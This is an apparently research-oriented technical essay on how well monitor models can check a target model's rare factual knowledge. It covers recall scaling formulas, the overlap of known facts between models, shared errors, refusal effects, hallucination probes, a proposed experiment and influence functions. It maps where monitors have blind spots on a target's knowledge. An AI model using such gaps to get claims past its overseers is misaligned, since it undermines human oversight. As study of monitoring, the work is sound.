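The formula is much better at predicting averages than individual pairs of model and monitor. Averaged over the 24 topics, it predicts recall of 0.67 for a 405B model and 0.17 for an 8B model, a gap of 0.50. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.64. The gap is 0.32 if the monitor is Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.32, but 0.58 if it is Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.05. A developer who picks a monitor by size alone could easily choose the one that knows less, since Llama 3.1 8B outscored Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.22.

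The position of the middle band is even less certain. Smith and colleagues also fitted the formula to a simpler measure, whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper. This is arguably closer to knowing a fact, and the fit was about as good (R² = 0.604), with coefficients of 2.08, 0.52 and −6.05. With these coefficients, the gap between 405B and 8B models is widest at about 41,000 works instead of 430,000, and the gap between 1,600B and 70B models is widest at about 34 works instead of 1,450. Both measures give the same general pattern, but a developer cannot use either to decide which topics to test first.

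An original quality score of 0.5 could mean that half of a model's references were perfect, or that all of them were real papers of only partial relevance, so the score isn't a probability of knowing something. The models also chose which references to give, so they could give the papers they knew best. A broad topic has more famous papers to choose from, which may explain part of the effect of S. A target asked about one particular paper would probably do worse than the formula predicts.

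Facts about the same subject can also differ greatly in how often they appear. Li points out that documents about a famous bridge repeat its name constantly but seldom mention the year it opened. Among the most prominent subjects in Li's questions, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years 47%. Models knew the founding years of museums about 10 percentage points less often than expected from their prominence, and those of journals 20 points more often. The button museum's opening date may therefore be harder to recall than a forecast based on the museum's popularity would suggest.

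Forecasts for a model with 1,600 billion parameters go beyond the data, because the largest model in the fit had 405 billion. All 16 fitted models were also dense, meaning they use every parameter for every word, whereas the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture of experts with 1,600 billion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly the forecast of 0.91. On rural dropout prevention it scored 0.43, well below the forecast of 0.56, though the 0.43 is based on at most ten references.

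Smith and colleagues report that mixtures of experts score below the curve for their total size. Some score far below it, such as Llama 4 Scout, which averaged 0.21 when the formula predicts about 0.48. But DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.85, slightly above the predicted 0.82, and Li found that mixtures of experts recalled slightly more than dense models of the same total size. Both studies found that total size is a useful guide to how much mixtures of experts recall, and Li found it a better guide than the number of parameters in use at a time.

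Extrapolating further is even riskier. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

The data are also observational, and larger models often have more or better training data, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the training data. All the references were in English, and nobody has tested whether the same coefficients work for dates, places or other kinds of fact. The formula predicts only recall, but a monitor may recognise a right answer it couldn't have produced.

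For many commercial models, a developer doesn't know P. Li estimates it from how many facts a model knows, but the 90% range runs from about a third to three times the estimate. An error that large in the target's size would move the forecast peak by a factor of about 6.5 in the number of works. Estimating size from recall in order to forecast recall is also circular. A developer who can ask both models factual questions would do better to compare their answers directly.

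## Checking whether different models know the same rare facts

Two models of the same size have a forecast gap of zero even if they know quite different facts. Researchers have to ask the target and the monitor the same questions to measure how much of their knowledge overlaps.

### Measuring the overlap

In this invented example, a target and a monitor each know 100 out of 1,000 museum founding years, and they have 40 of those in common:

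| | Monitor knows | Monitor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Target knows | 40 | 60 |
| Target doesn't know | 60 | 840 |

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 40 / (40 + 60 + 60) = 0.25 for known facts and 840 / (840 + 60 + 60) = 0.875 for unknown facts, so the models seem to overlap much more in what they don't know than in what they know.

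Much of this contrast is because known facts are rare in the example. If the two models' knowledge were unrelated, the monitor would know 10% of the target's 100 facts, so the two would share 10.

| Measure | In the example | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of known facts | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Jaccard similarity of unknown facts | 0.875 | 0.82 |
| Share of the target's known facts that the monitor also knows | 40% | 10% |

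The models have far more known facts in common than chance would predict, but the number of facts neither knows is only slightly higher than chance would predict. Both comparisons describe the same table, in which the 40 shared facts determine the other three numbers once each model's total is fixed at 100. The last row is the most useful for oversight because the monitor may have a blind spot on the other 60% of what the target knows.

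Researchers can also count how often two models give the same wrong answer. Suppose both give a wrong year for 600 of the 840 facts that neither knows, and the same wrong year for 12 of those 600, or 2%. Random guesses among 500 years would match about once. With only ten plausible wrong answers, random guesses would match about 60 times, so the number of matches expected by chance depends on the type of question.

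Facts that neither model knows are usually harmless in oversight, unless both models have learned the same error. For example, a monitor that has learned the same false date as the target will confirm the date.

### Five models and 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues tested five models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a supporting sentence from the article. They used a separate model, GLM-5.2, to write questions about the facts in Arabic and English. They put every question eight times to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, then labelled each fact known, weak or unknown for each model.

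The share of facts that a model did not know ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, the share was at least 58% for every model.

Between models from different developers, the Jaccard similarity was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones, which is the basis for the paper's title, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. The contrast reverses when the overlap is compared with chance. Unknown facts overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as chance would produce, and known facts 5 to 12 times as much. The abstract reports that the overlap in unknown facts is above chance but omits the comparison for known facts, which appears in the main text. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge the reversal, but argue that the uncorrected figures matter to someone who wants to reuse one model's list of unknown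 facts for another model.

The uncorrected figure for unknown facts could hardly have been low. In Arabic, Llama did not know 93.0% of the facts and gpt-oss-120B did not know 75.2%. Given those rates, the Jaccard similarity of their unknown facts had to be between 0.68 and 0.81, regardless of which facts each model knew. It would be 0.71 if the two models' knowledge were unrelated.

A difference in how many facts two models know also limits their similarity. Llama knew at most 7% of the Arabic facts and gpt-oss-120B about 14.6%, so their similarity couldn't exceed 0.48 even if gpt-oss-120B knew everything Llama did. A low similarity may therefore mean that one model knows fewer facts rather than different ones.

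Still, random variation in the answers can't explain most of the differences. When Aijaz and colleagues retested Gemma-4-12B on a sample of facts, the overlap between the facts it knew in the two tests was 0.87, well above the overlap between any two models from different developers. This supports the idea that peers know different rare facts, although the paper doesn't separate that from the effect of some models knowing more facts than others.

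In Arabic, the Gemma 12B model knew 6.5% of the facts and the Gemma 31B model knew 12.9%, with a similarity of 0.40, which implies that they shared about 5.5% of all the facts. Those shared facts made up about 85% of what the smaller model knew, but only 43% of what the larger one knew. A 12B monitor overseeing the 31B model would therefore lack reliable recall of the other 57% of the facts its target knew, or 47% in English. The smaller model knew some of these facts weakly rather than not at all, and it might recognise others when it saw the answer.

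Some of the labels are wrong. When other models regraded samples of the answers, their grades differed from the original ones in an estimated 5% to 13% of cases, mostly because the original grading had marked correct answers wrong. The tested models therefore know somewhat more than the results indicate. The facts all come from a single source about one region's culture, so the overlap could be different for medicine or software.

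### Flagging unknown facts cheaply

One attempt per question is usually enough to find an unknown fact. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a test that flagged a fact as unknown whenever a single answer was wrong. Depending on the model, 91% to 97% of the flags matched the label based on all eight attempts. Flagging every fact would have matched that label 71% to 88% of the time. Telling known facts from weak ones took at least four attempts.

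A developer can therefore ask every question once and repeat only those the model gets right. For Gemma-4-12B, this would cut the work from about 39 hours to 7 on a server with eight H100 processors.

A probe can flag facts a model doesn't know without the model generating any answers. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the question had AUCs of 0.95 for Llama, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B, while a fact's popularity alone gave an AUC of at most 0.60. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the test left out weak facts and its unknown facts were ones the model never got right in eight attempts. The test also didn't include a comparison with a peer's hidden states, so the results don't show how much of the signal is private to the model.

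A list of facts that one model doesn't know can also be used to predict what another model doesn't know. When the two models came from different developers, the second model also didn't know 76% to 99% of the facts on the list. This was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing.

That shortcut is a poor way to look for blind spots, though. If a developer uses the monitor's list for the target, the mistakes on the list are the very facts the developer needs to find, because the target at least partly knows them and the monitor doesn't. It would be better to ask the target every question once, ask the monitor the ones the target gets right, and repeat any that the monitor gets wrong. Gemma-4-12B answered only 8.5% of the Arabic questions correctly on a single attempt, so with a similar target, more than 90% of the questions would drop out at the first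 step.

Letting a monitor reason for longer probably won't supply many of the missing facts. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of facts Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B both wrote about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts as for known ones, but still nearly always got the unknown ones wrong.

### Models that make the same mistakes

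Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, the logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy, and a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Li also compared models in pairs on the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6.

Models from the same developer overlapped more in the facts they knew than models from different developers, but Li found that this overlap couldn't distinguish versions of one model from separately trained models that were both strong. Shared wrong answers distinguished them better. When models from different developers were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 2% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

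When two models give the same wrong answer at least 30% of the time, Li interprets this as a sign that they use the same underlying weights. Li interprets a rate below 10% as a sign that they were trained separately. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer 89% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never did. The rate for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 was below 10%. A newer version of the target may therefore be about as independent in its errors as another company's model, but a developer can't tell from the version number whether it is.

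This complicates the choice of a monitor. A model closely related to the target may be better at predicting its behaviour, as the debate over *Looking Inward* suggests, but may also approve more of its mistakes.

The individual rates are uncertain because they are based on few questions. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had only 9 shared errors, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had 15. GPT-5 and Grok-4 come from different companies but gave the same wrong answer on 38% of 21 questions, and Li can't explain this with confidence.

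Style can also distort comparisons between different companies' models by affecting which answers count as wrong. About half of the questions in the hardest tiers ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the scoring favoured Claude models, perhaps because they tend to cite more evidence. It also flagged a quarter of the questions about researchers because several people shared the name. Two models might accurately describe different people with the same name and appear to disagree about one person.

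Li's question selection may also hide real differences between models. When a smaller reference model answered a question correctly and a larger one didn't, Li assumed the question was ambiguous and dropped it. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Some probably were ambiguous, but others may have tested facts that only the smaller model knew. The remaining questions may therefore make models' knowledge seem more alike, and more closely tied to size, than it is.

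### How refusals distort the scores

On the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%. Most of the difference comes from questions that Claude declined to answer. The table uses Li's figures for these two models and several others, some of them newer. The last two columns are approximate because an answer about a researcher could earn half credit.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
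|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 31% | 2% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 29% | 38% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 7% | 80% | 65% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were right about equally often when they answered, but they may not know equally many of the facts, because Claude may have answered only the questions it was surest about. From this score alone, Claude could know anywhere from about 20% of the facts, if it knew none of the answers it withheld, to about 90%, if it knew all of them.

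Models of similar size and age can differ in caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Li thinks this reflects a change in refusal policy more than a loss of knowledge, but can't prove it. The questions about researchers also told models to say if they didn't know the person. Caution can also vary with language. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic but only 5.0% in English.

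Refusals can make two models with identical knowledge look very different. Suppose both know the same 67 facts out of 100, but one states only 20 of them and refuses to give the rest. The measured Jaccard similarity is then 20/67, or 0.30, when it should be 1. Researchers testing for overlap should count refusals separately from wrong answers, then ask the model for its best guess. When testing a monitor, they should also show it the target's answer and ask whether it is correct, because a model that refuses to give a date may still judge one it is shown.

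Newer models can also differ in which version of a fact they report. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on 1,094 questions that each had two documented answers. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as either 26 or 27 August 1910. Kimi K3 gave both answers most often, on 52.4% of the questions, compared with 50.2% for GPT-5.5 and 45.0% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

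Claude Opus 4.8 gave at least one documented answer and no wrong ones on 94.6% of these questions, close to GPT-5.5's 97.4%. The questions are probably easier than those in Li's sixth tier, so this doesn't settle how much Claude knows in that tier. But they do show that a test can also underestimate overlap by accepting only one documented answer. If it accepts only 26 August, for example, it will count a model that learned 27 August as not knowing the fact. A monitor that knows only one of the dates could make the same mistake about the target.

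### Why a monitor can't write its own test

The easiest way to get test questions is to ask a language model for them. Li did this with GPT-5, specifying how obscure the facts should be. About 82% of the questions were in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested. Li concludes that a model can't reliably write factual questions beyond its own knowledge.

That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 correctly answered 80% of the fifth-tier questions and 44% of the sixth-tier ones. It had learned many obscure facts that it apparently didn't generate questions about. Li also used this method mainly to fill the easier tiers, so the 82% may overstate the problem.

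A monitor can't supply the right answers for a test of its own blind spots, because those are facts it doesn't know. It would mostly write questions about facts it does know, so a good score would be weak evidence about what it misses.

A model can still write the questions if the facts come from documents. Aijaz and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write questions from Wikipedia articles, and most of the facts were unknown to all five models. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data.

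Someone still has to choose the documents, and models differ in which subjects they bring up. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedias from memory, all starting from the engineer Vannevar Bush. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three. This doesn't measure shared knowledge, because a model may leave out subjects it knows well. But it suggests that a developer should let the target propose subjects and then look for documents about them, since the monitor might never suggest a subject like the Tarnholt Button Museum.

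The answer key needs checking as well. If it is wrong, models that know the true answer are marked wrong, and they all appear not to know the fact and to make the same mistake. Li took many answers from Wikidata and found that other sources confirmed about 95% of its founding years but only 25% of its company headquarters. Every question whose answer Li corrected moved from the seventh tier to the fifth, because models that had been marked wrong were right. When several models give the same "wrong" answer, a developer should check the answer key first.

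## Testing whether the self-knowledge advantage grows as facts get rarer

Peers know different rare facts, so a monitor could learn things about rare facts from a target's hidden states that it could not learn from a peer's. A researcher could test this directly by sorting questions by how often the facts appear in training data, then measuring the self-knowledge advantage in each group. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Ashuach and colleagues, whose disagreement subsets gave the clearest sign of an advantage on facts, didn't sort their questions by popularity, and the studies that did sort them didn't include a peer's hidden states. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it is mixed.

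### Unfamiliar names and misleading associations

A model can get a fact wrong because it has learned nothing about the subject, or because it has learned something misleading. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The two names appear together so often that the model links them strongly, and it wrongly uses that link to answer a question about his birthplace. If the same model says that an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the answer is only a guess. The paper calls the Chicago error an associated hallucination and the Portland error an unassociated one.

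They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each question again while blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the later words. If this changed the model's next-word probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated. They then sorted Llama's answers by the monthly page views of each person's Wikipedia article:

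| Popularity group | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Llama's errors about obscure people were almost all guesses, but nearly a third of its errors about well-known people came from real associations. This matters because a probe on the model's hidden states detects guesses much better than it detects errors that come from real associations. The next table gives AUCs for telling Llama's correct answers from each kind of error.

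| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The difference comes from how models recall facts. A model's early layers gather what it has learned about the name, its middle layers pass this to the end of the question, and its late layers pick out an answer. When the name is unfamiliar, little information reaches the end, so the hidden states there are similar across questions. At layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers (1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction). A probe can learn to recognise this difference. With a familiar name like Obama, plenty of information reaches the end whether the answer is right or wrong, and the similarity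 is about 0.2 in both cases. The probe can then detect that the model has recalled something, but usually can't tell whether it is correct.

Part of this result follows from the sorting rule, which classes an error as associated if it depends heavily on the name, as correct answers do. However, Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the model. The cutoff is also rough because it is an average over correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below it, and an error that depended on the name only slightly less than average counts as unassociated.

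These results suggest that the target's own signal works best on rare facts, but the self-knowledge advantage also depends on how well a peer does. Page views alone, which anyone can look up, had an AUC of 0.87 on unassociated errors. Popularity predicted these errors so well partly because the questions mixed famous and obscure people. On the obscure facts that Aijaz and colleagues tested, self-probes did far better than popularity or question length. The probes had clearly detected something other than these two, although a peer's hidden states might reveal it too.

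A rough calculation suggests room for a sizeable advantage. In Arabic, Gemma-4-12B knew about 43% of the facts that Gemma-4-31B knew, but only about 1% of the facts that Gemma-4-31B didn't know. Predicting that the larger model knows a fact only when the smaller one does would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.43 − 0.01)/2 = 0.71. The larger model's own probe reached 0.89, though on an easier test that left out weakly known facts. A probe on the smaller model could beat 0.71, since that model's hidden states also reflect how obscure the question is. It could also do worse, since it would only be estimating what the smaller model knows.

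### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes every time it answers the same question. They took a model's usual answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. For four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one probe to tell correct answers from self-consistent errors and another to tell correct answers from errors that varied. They used trivia and science questions, with equal numbers of each kind of error.

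The self-probes had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors. On self-consistent errors, their AUCs were 0.064 to 0.135 lower. The drop was usually larger for probes trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse. A method that looks for disagreement among a model's answers scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, about as good as guessing or worse, because the answers hardly disagree.

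Tan and colleagues found that a second model's hidden states helped detect the target's errors. They gave the second model the question and the target's answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score of a probe trained on the target's own hidden states. Over the eight combinations of model and dataset, this raised the AUC by an average of 0.057 on self-consistent errors, which were harder to detect from the target's hidden states alone, and 0.028 on varying ones. The second model can help because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

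Some of the gain came from the second model's knowledge of the facts, because it received the answer. The second model was also larger than the target in all eight combinations. Tan and colleagues tried second models of other sizes on science questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target. The target's own probe had an AUC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Second model alone | Both models | Gain from adding the target |
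|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.000 |

The last column resembles the joint test of a target and a peer, except that the second model sees the answer and all the errors are of one kind. The target's hidden states helped the small models a little and the large ones hardly at all. A developer whose monitor is ten times the target's size may therefore gain little from the target's hidden states on these errors, but most developers who need this kind of help have a monitor smaller than the target.

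Models make self-consistent errors about obscure subjects as well as famous ones. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" every time. He plays football. The paper counts an error as repeated if at least two of three wrong answers agree, which is a looser test than 16 out of 16. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 65.0% of its errors on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, and 66.5% on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 58.8% and 76.9%. The share of repeated errors may therefore depend on a subject's popularity for Qwen, but hardly at all for Llama.

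Models also differ in which errors they repeat. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two models that write by gradually filling in masked words, had 347 failed questions in common. Both models repeated errors on only 67 of these, partly because Dream repeated far fewer errors in general.

Results from Huang and colleagues suggest why the advantage might even be larger on common facts. They measured how highly a model ranked the right answer when it was confidently wrong. The median rank was 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, but on PopQA it was 16 for one model and 42 for another. If the target ranks the right answer high, its hidden states might contain a trace of that answer that a peer's hidden states lack. On rare facts, the target often has no such trace.

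### Signs that a peer does nearly as well

Other experiments suggest that any advantage is small, however rare the facts are. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes on five models, each reading its own text and text written by the others. It reports that the AUC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of its usual value when the text came from another model. The probes were given the text they were assessing, so this is weaker evidence about predictions made before the target answers.

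A small model can sometimes even outperform the target. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the exact word where a false statement begins. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, found the start of Mistral-7B's errors slightly better than Mistral did when both used the best classifier for this comparison. SmolLM2 scored 0.242 and Mistral 0.221, while guessing scores 0.005. However, the test included only 57 words that began an error, and Mistral did better with two simpler classifiers.

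A model's reports of what it knows seem to reflect a subject's general prominence in training text more than the model's own knowledge. Li and Shi (2026) reached this conclusion in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* after testing whether 36 models recognised 4,685 people, tools and other subjects. The subject alone explained 56% of the variation in recognition, and general differences between models explained 9%. The remaining 35% includes chance as well as differences in which subjects particular models know. But hidden states can contain information that a model's reports leave out, so these results don't rule out a useful self-probe.

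### Three predictions

These findings are compatible with three different patterns.

- **The advantage is largest for the rarest facts.** Peers have few of these facts in common, and nearly all the errors are guesses about unfamiliar names, which the target's hidden states reveal well.
- **The advantage is largest near the threshold of recall**, where the target gets about half the facts right. Which of these facts a model has stored may depend on accidents of training, such as when a document appeared. Far below the threshold, the few right answers are mostly lucky guesses, which are hard for any probe to predict. Far above it, both models know most of the facts, and more of the errors are wrong associations.
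- **The advantage is flat.** Probes mostly detect public features of the question, and the private part adds about the same amount at every frequency.

With invented numbers, the three patterns might look like this:

| Documents stating the fact | Target's accuracy | Largest for rarest | Largest near threshold | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10–100 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
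| 100–1,000 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Over 10,000 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A study limited to the bottom three rows couldn't distinguish the first two patterns, because the advantage grows as facts get rarer in both. To tell them apart, it would also need facts so rare that the target almost always fails. Testing a larger target would provide another check, because its threshold lies at rarer facts. An advantage that peaks at the threshold should then peak higher in the table, while one that is largest for the rarest facts should still be largest in the top row.

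The test has to measure how often each fact appears, not how often its subject appears. Li found a gap between recall of names and founding years for prominent subjects, but it nearly disappeared for obscure ones, where models recalled 30% of names and 26% of founding years. If a researcher sorted questions by the museum's fame, each group would mix facts above and below the threshold, which could hide a real peak in the results.

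### Designing the missing experiment

Using a single type of fact, such as founding years, a researcher could run the test as follows.

1. Collect facts from an open training corpus and sort them into five groups by the number of documents that state them.
2. Put every question to a target, a peer of the same size and a third model. Save their hidden states before they answer, then grade the target's and the peer's answers.
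3. Train probes on equal numbers of questions from each group, so that they don't get more practice on common facts.
4. On new questions in each group, measure how much the target's hidden states add to the peer's. Subtract what the third model's hidden states add. Also compare the self-probe and peer probe on the disagreements, to connect the results with earlier work.
5. Swap the target and the peer, then repeat the test with a larger pair.
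6. Ask the target several more times about the facts it got wrong, and score repeated and varying errors separately.

The last step, separating out repeated errors, helps explain any decline in the advantage on common facts. If the advantage is then the same at every frequency, the decline came from the kinds of error rather than from rarity itself.

Aijaz and colleagues' dataset of 791,060 facts would be a convenient source of rare ones, since it is already sorted into ten popularity groups and 13 subject areas. However, in Arabic, Gemma-4-12B didn't know 91% of the facts in the least popular group and still didn't know 82% in the most popular. Almost all of the dataset is below that model's threshold, so a researcher would have to add common facts.

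The dataset also uses page views instead of document counts. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probabilities that 22 models gave to names. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, which is probably good enough for sorting names into a few wide groups. Sorting by the target's own probabilities could hide some of the advantage that the experiment is meant to measure, because those probabilities are part of the target's private signal.

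### How many questions the experiment needs

When half the answers are right and the AUC is near 0.5, the standard error of an AUC from n questions is about

√(1 / (3n))

Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on about 1,600 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions in Ashuach and colleagues' study, which gives the measured advantage a standard error of 0.014. Splitting those 1,600 questions into five equal groups by rarity would raise the standard error to 0.032 in each group. Most of the advantages in the study were between 0.015 and 0.034, so groups of 320 would be far too small to reveal a trend.

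With about 3,300 disagreements in each group, the standard error falls to 0.01. Five groups need about 16,500 disagreements, so if the models disagree on 20% of questions, the researcher has to ask about 80,000 questions.

This calculation is for one AUC, but the advantage is a difference between two. If the self-probe and peer probe were tested on separate questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 times as large. Testing both on the same questions usually reduces it, because an unusually easy or hard sample shifts both AUCs in the same direction. If r is the correlation between the chance errors in the two AUCs, then

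standard error of the difference = standard error of one AUC × √(2(1 − r))

| r | Standard error of the advantage with 3,300 disagreements | Disagreements per group for a standard error of 0.01 | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 6,700 | 167,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 3,300 | 83,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 1,300 | 33,000 |

The estimate of 80,000 questions therefore assumes that r is about 0.5. On disagreements, r could be near zero or negative, because the peer's signal about itself pushes its scores in the wrong direction. A researcher can estimate r in a pilot study by repeatedly resampling the questions with replacement and calculating both AUCs on each sample.

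Finding a trend takes more data than finding an advantage, because it requires comparing groups. If each group's advantage has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between two groups' advantages has a standard error of 0.014. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.03 only a little more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,800 disagreements per group, or 145,000 questions in all if r is 0.5.

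The rarest facts also produce fewer disagreements. If each model knows 5% of them, and the other model also knows 40% of those, the two disagree on 6% of the questions. The researcher would need 55,000 questions in that group alone to find 3,300 disagreements.

The joint test uses every question, so it needs many fewer of them. If the target gets a share p of the answers right, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about √(1 / (12np(1 − p))). To reach a standard error of 0.01, a group needs about 3,300 questions when p is 50% and 17,500 when p is 5% or 95%. With the accuracies in the table of predictions, the five groups need about 49,000 questions in total. Pairing should also help more here, since both probes use the peer's hidden states and their errors are likely to be strongly correlated.

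A stronger signal would reduce these numbers. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layers instead of an average across layers, the three smaller models' advantages on facts rose to between 0.030 and 0.081. A researcher could use separate questions to choose the layers, so that the choice doesn't inflate the result.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. At the speed Aijaz and colleagues reached when testing Gemma-4-12B, answering 80,000 questions once each would take about 15 minutes on the same server. Checking the answer key and counting how many documents state each fact would take much longer.

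## Tracing facts to the documents that taught them

Counting the training documents that mention a fact doesn't show which ones the model learned it from. Data attribution estimates how the model's answer would change if particular documents had been missing from its training.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Contributive attribution means looking for the documents that shaped a model's behaviour, while corroborative attribution means looking for documents that support an answer, whether or not the model learned from them. A developer who wants to predict blind spots can use the first to investigate where the target got a fact and the second to investigate whether the monitor could have read it somewhere.

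### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a developer deleted one document and retrained the model. They need only the finished model, whereas measuring the change directly would take a training run for each document.

1. Calculate the loss of the answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "1931". A confident model has a low loss.
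2. Calculate the gradient of that loss. This is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
3. Calculate the same kind of gradient for the loss on a training document's text.
4. Combine the two gradients, correcting for curvature:

influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ · g_document

H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradients, averaged over the training data, change as the parameters move. Where they change quickly (high curvature), many other documents constrain the parameter, so deleting one of them hardly moves it. A positive influence means that deleting the document would raise the answer's loss, by an estimated amount equal to the influence divided by n, the number of training documents.

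Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first affects how it writes dates in general and has a curvature of 10. The second affects little besides text about the museum and has a curvature of 1. If the two don't interact, the correction divides the first product by 10 and the second by 1. If the answer's gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient for the museum's own web page is (0.5, 2), the page's influence is 0.5/10 + 2/1 = 2.05.

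| Document | Gradient | Ignoring curvature | With curvature | With curvature, scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of historical dates | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Museum's web page | (0.5, 2) | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.97 |
| Long tourist guide | (10, 3) | 13.0 | 4.00 | 0.87 |

Without the curvature correction, the web page ranks last, below a list of dates unrelated to the museum. The correction moves it above the list, but the tourist guide still ranks first because it is long and has large gradients. The last column removes this effect by comparing only the directions of the corrected gradients, and the web page then ranks first. If the model had 1,000 training documents, deleting the web page would raise the answer's loss by about 0.002, which would lower the probability of "1931" by about 0.2% of its value.

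The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, but developers of language models usually stop earlier, and the standard fixes change what the formula estimates (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). Scores for single documents can also miss the effects of groups. If a model learned a date from 40 tourist websites that all state it, deleting any one of them would change almost nothing.

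### Fitting the calculation to a large model

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries. The simplest workaround is to ignore curvature and compare gradients directly. Another method, K-FAC, approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller tables.

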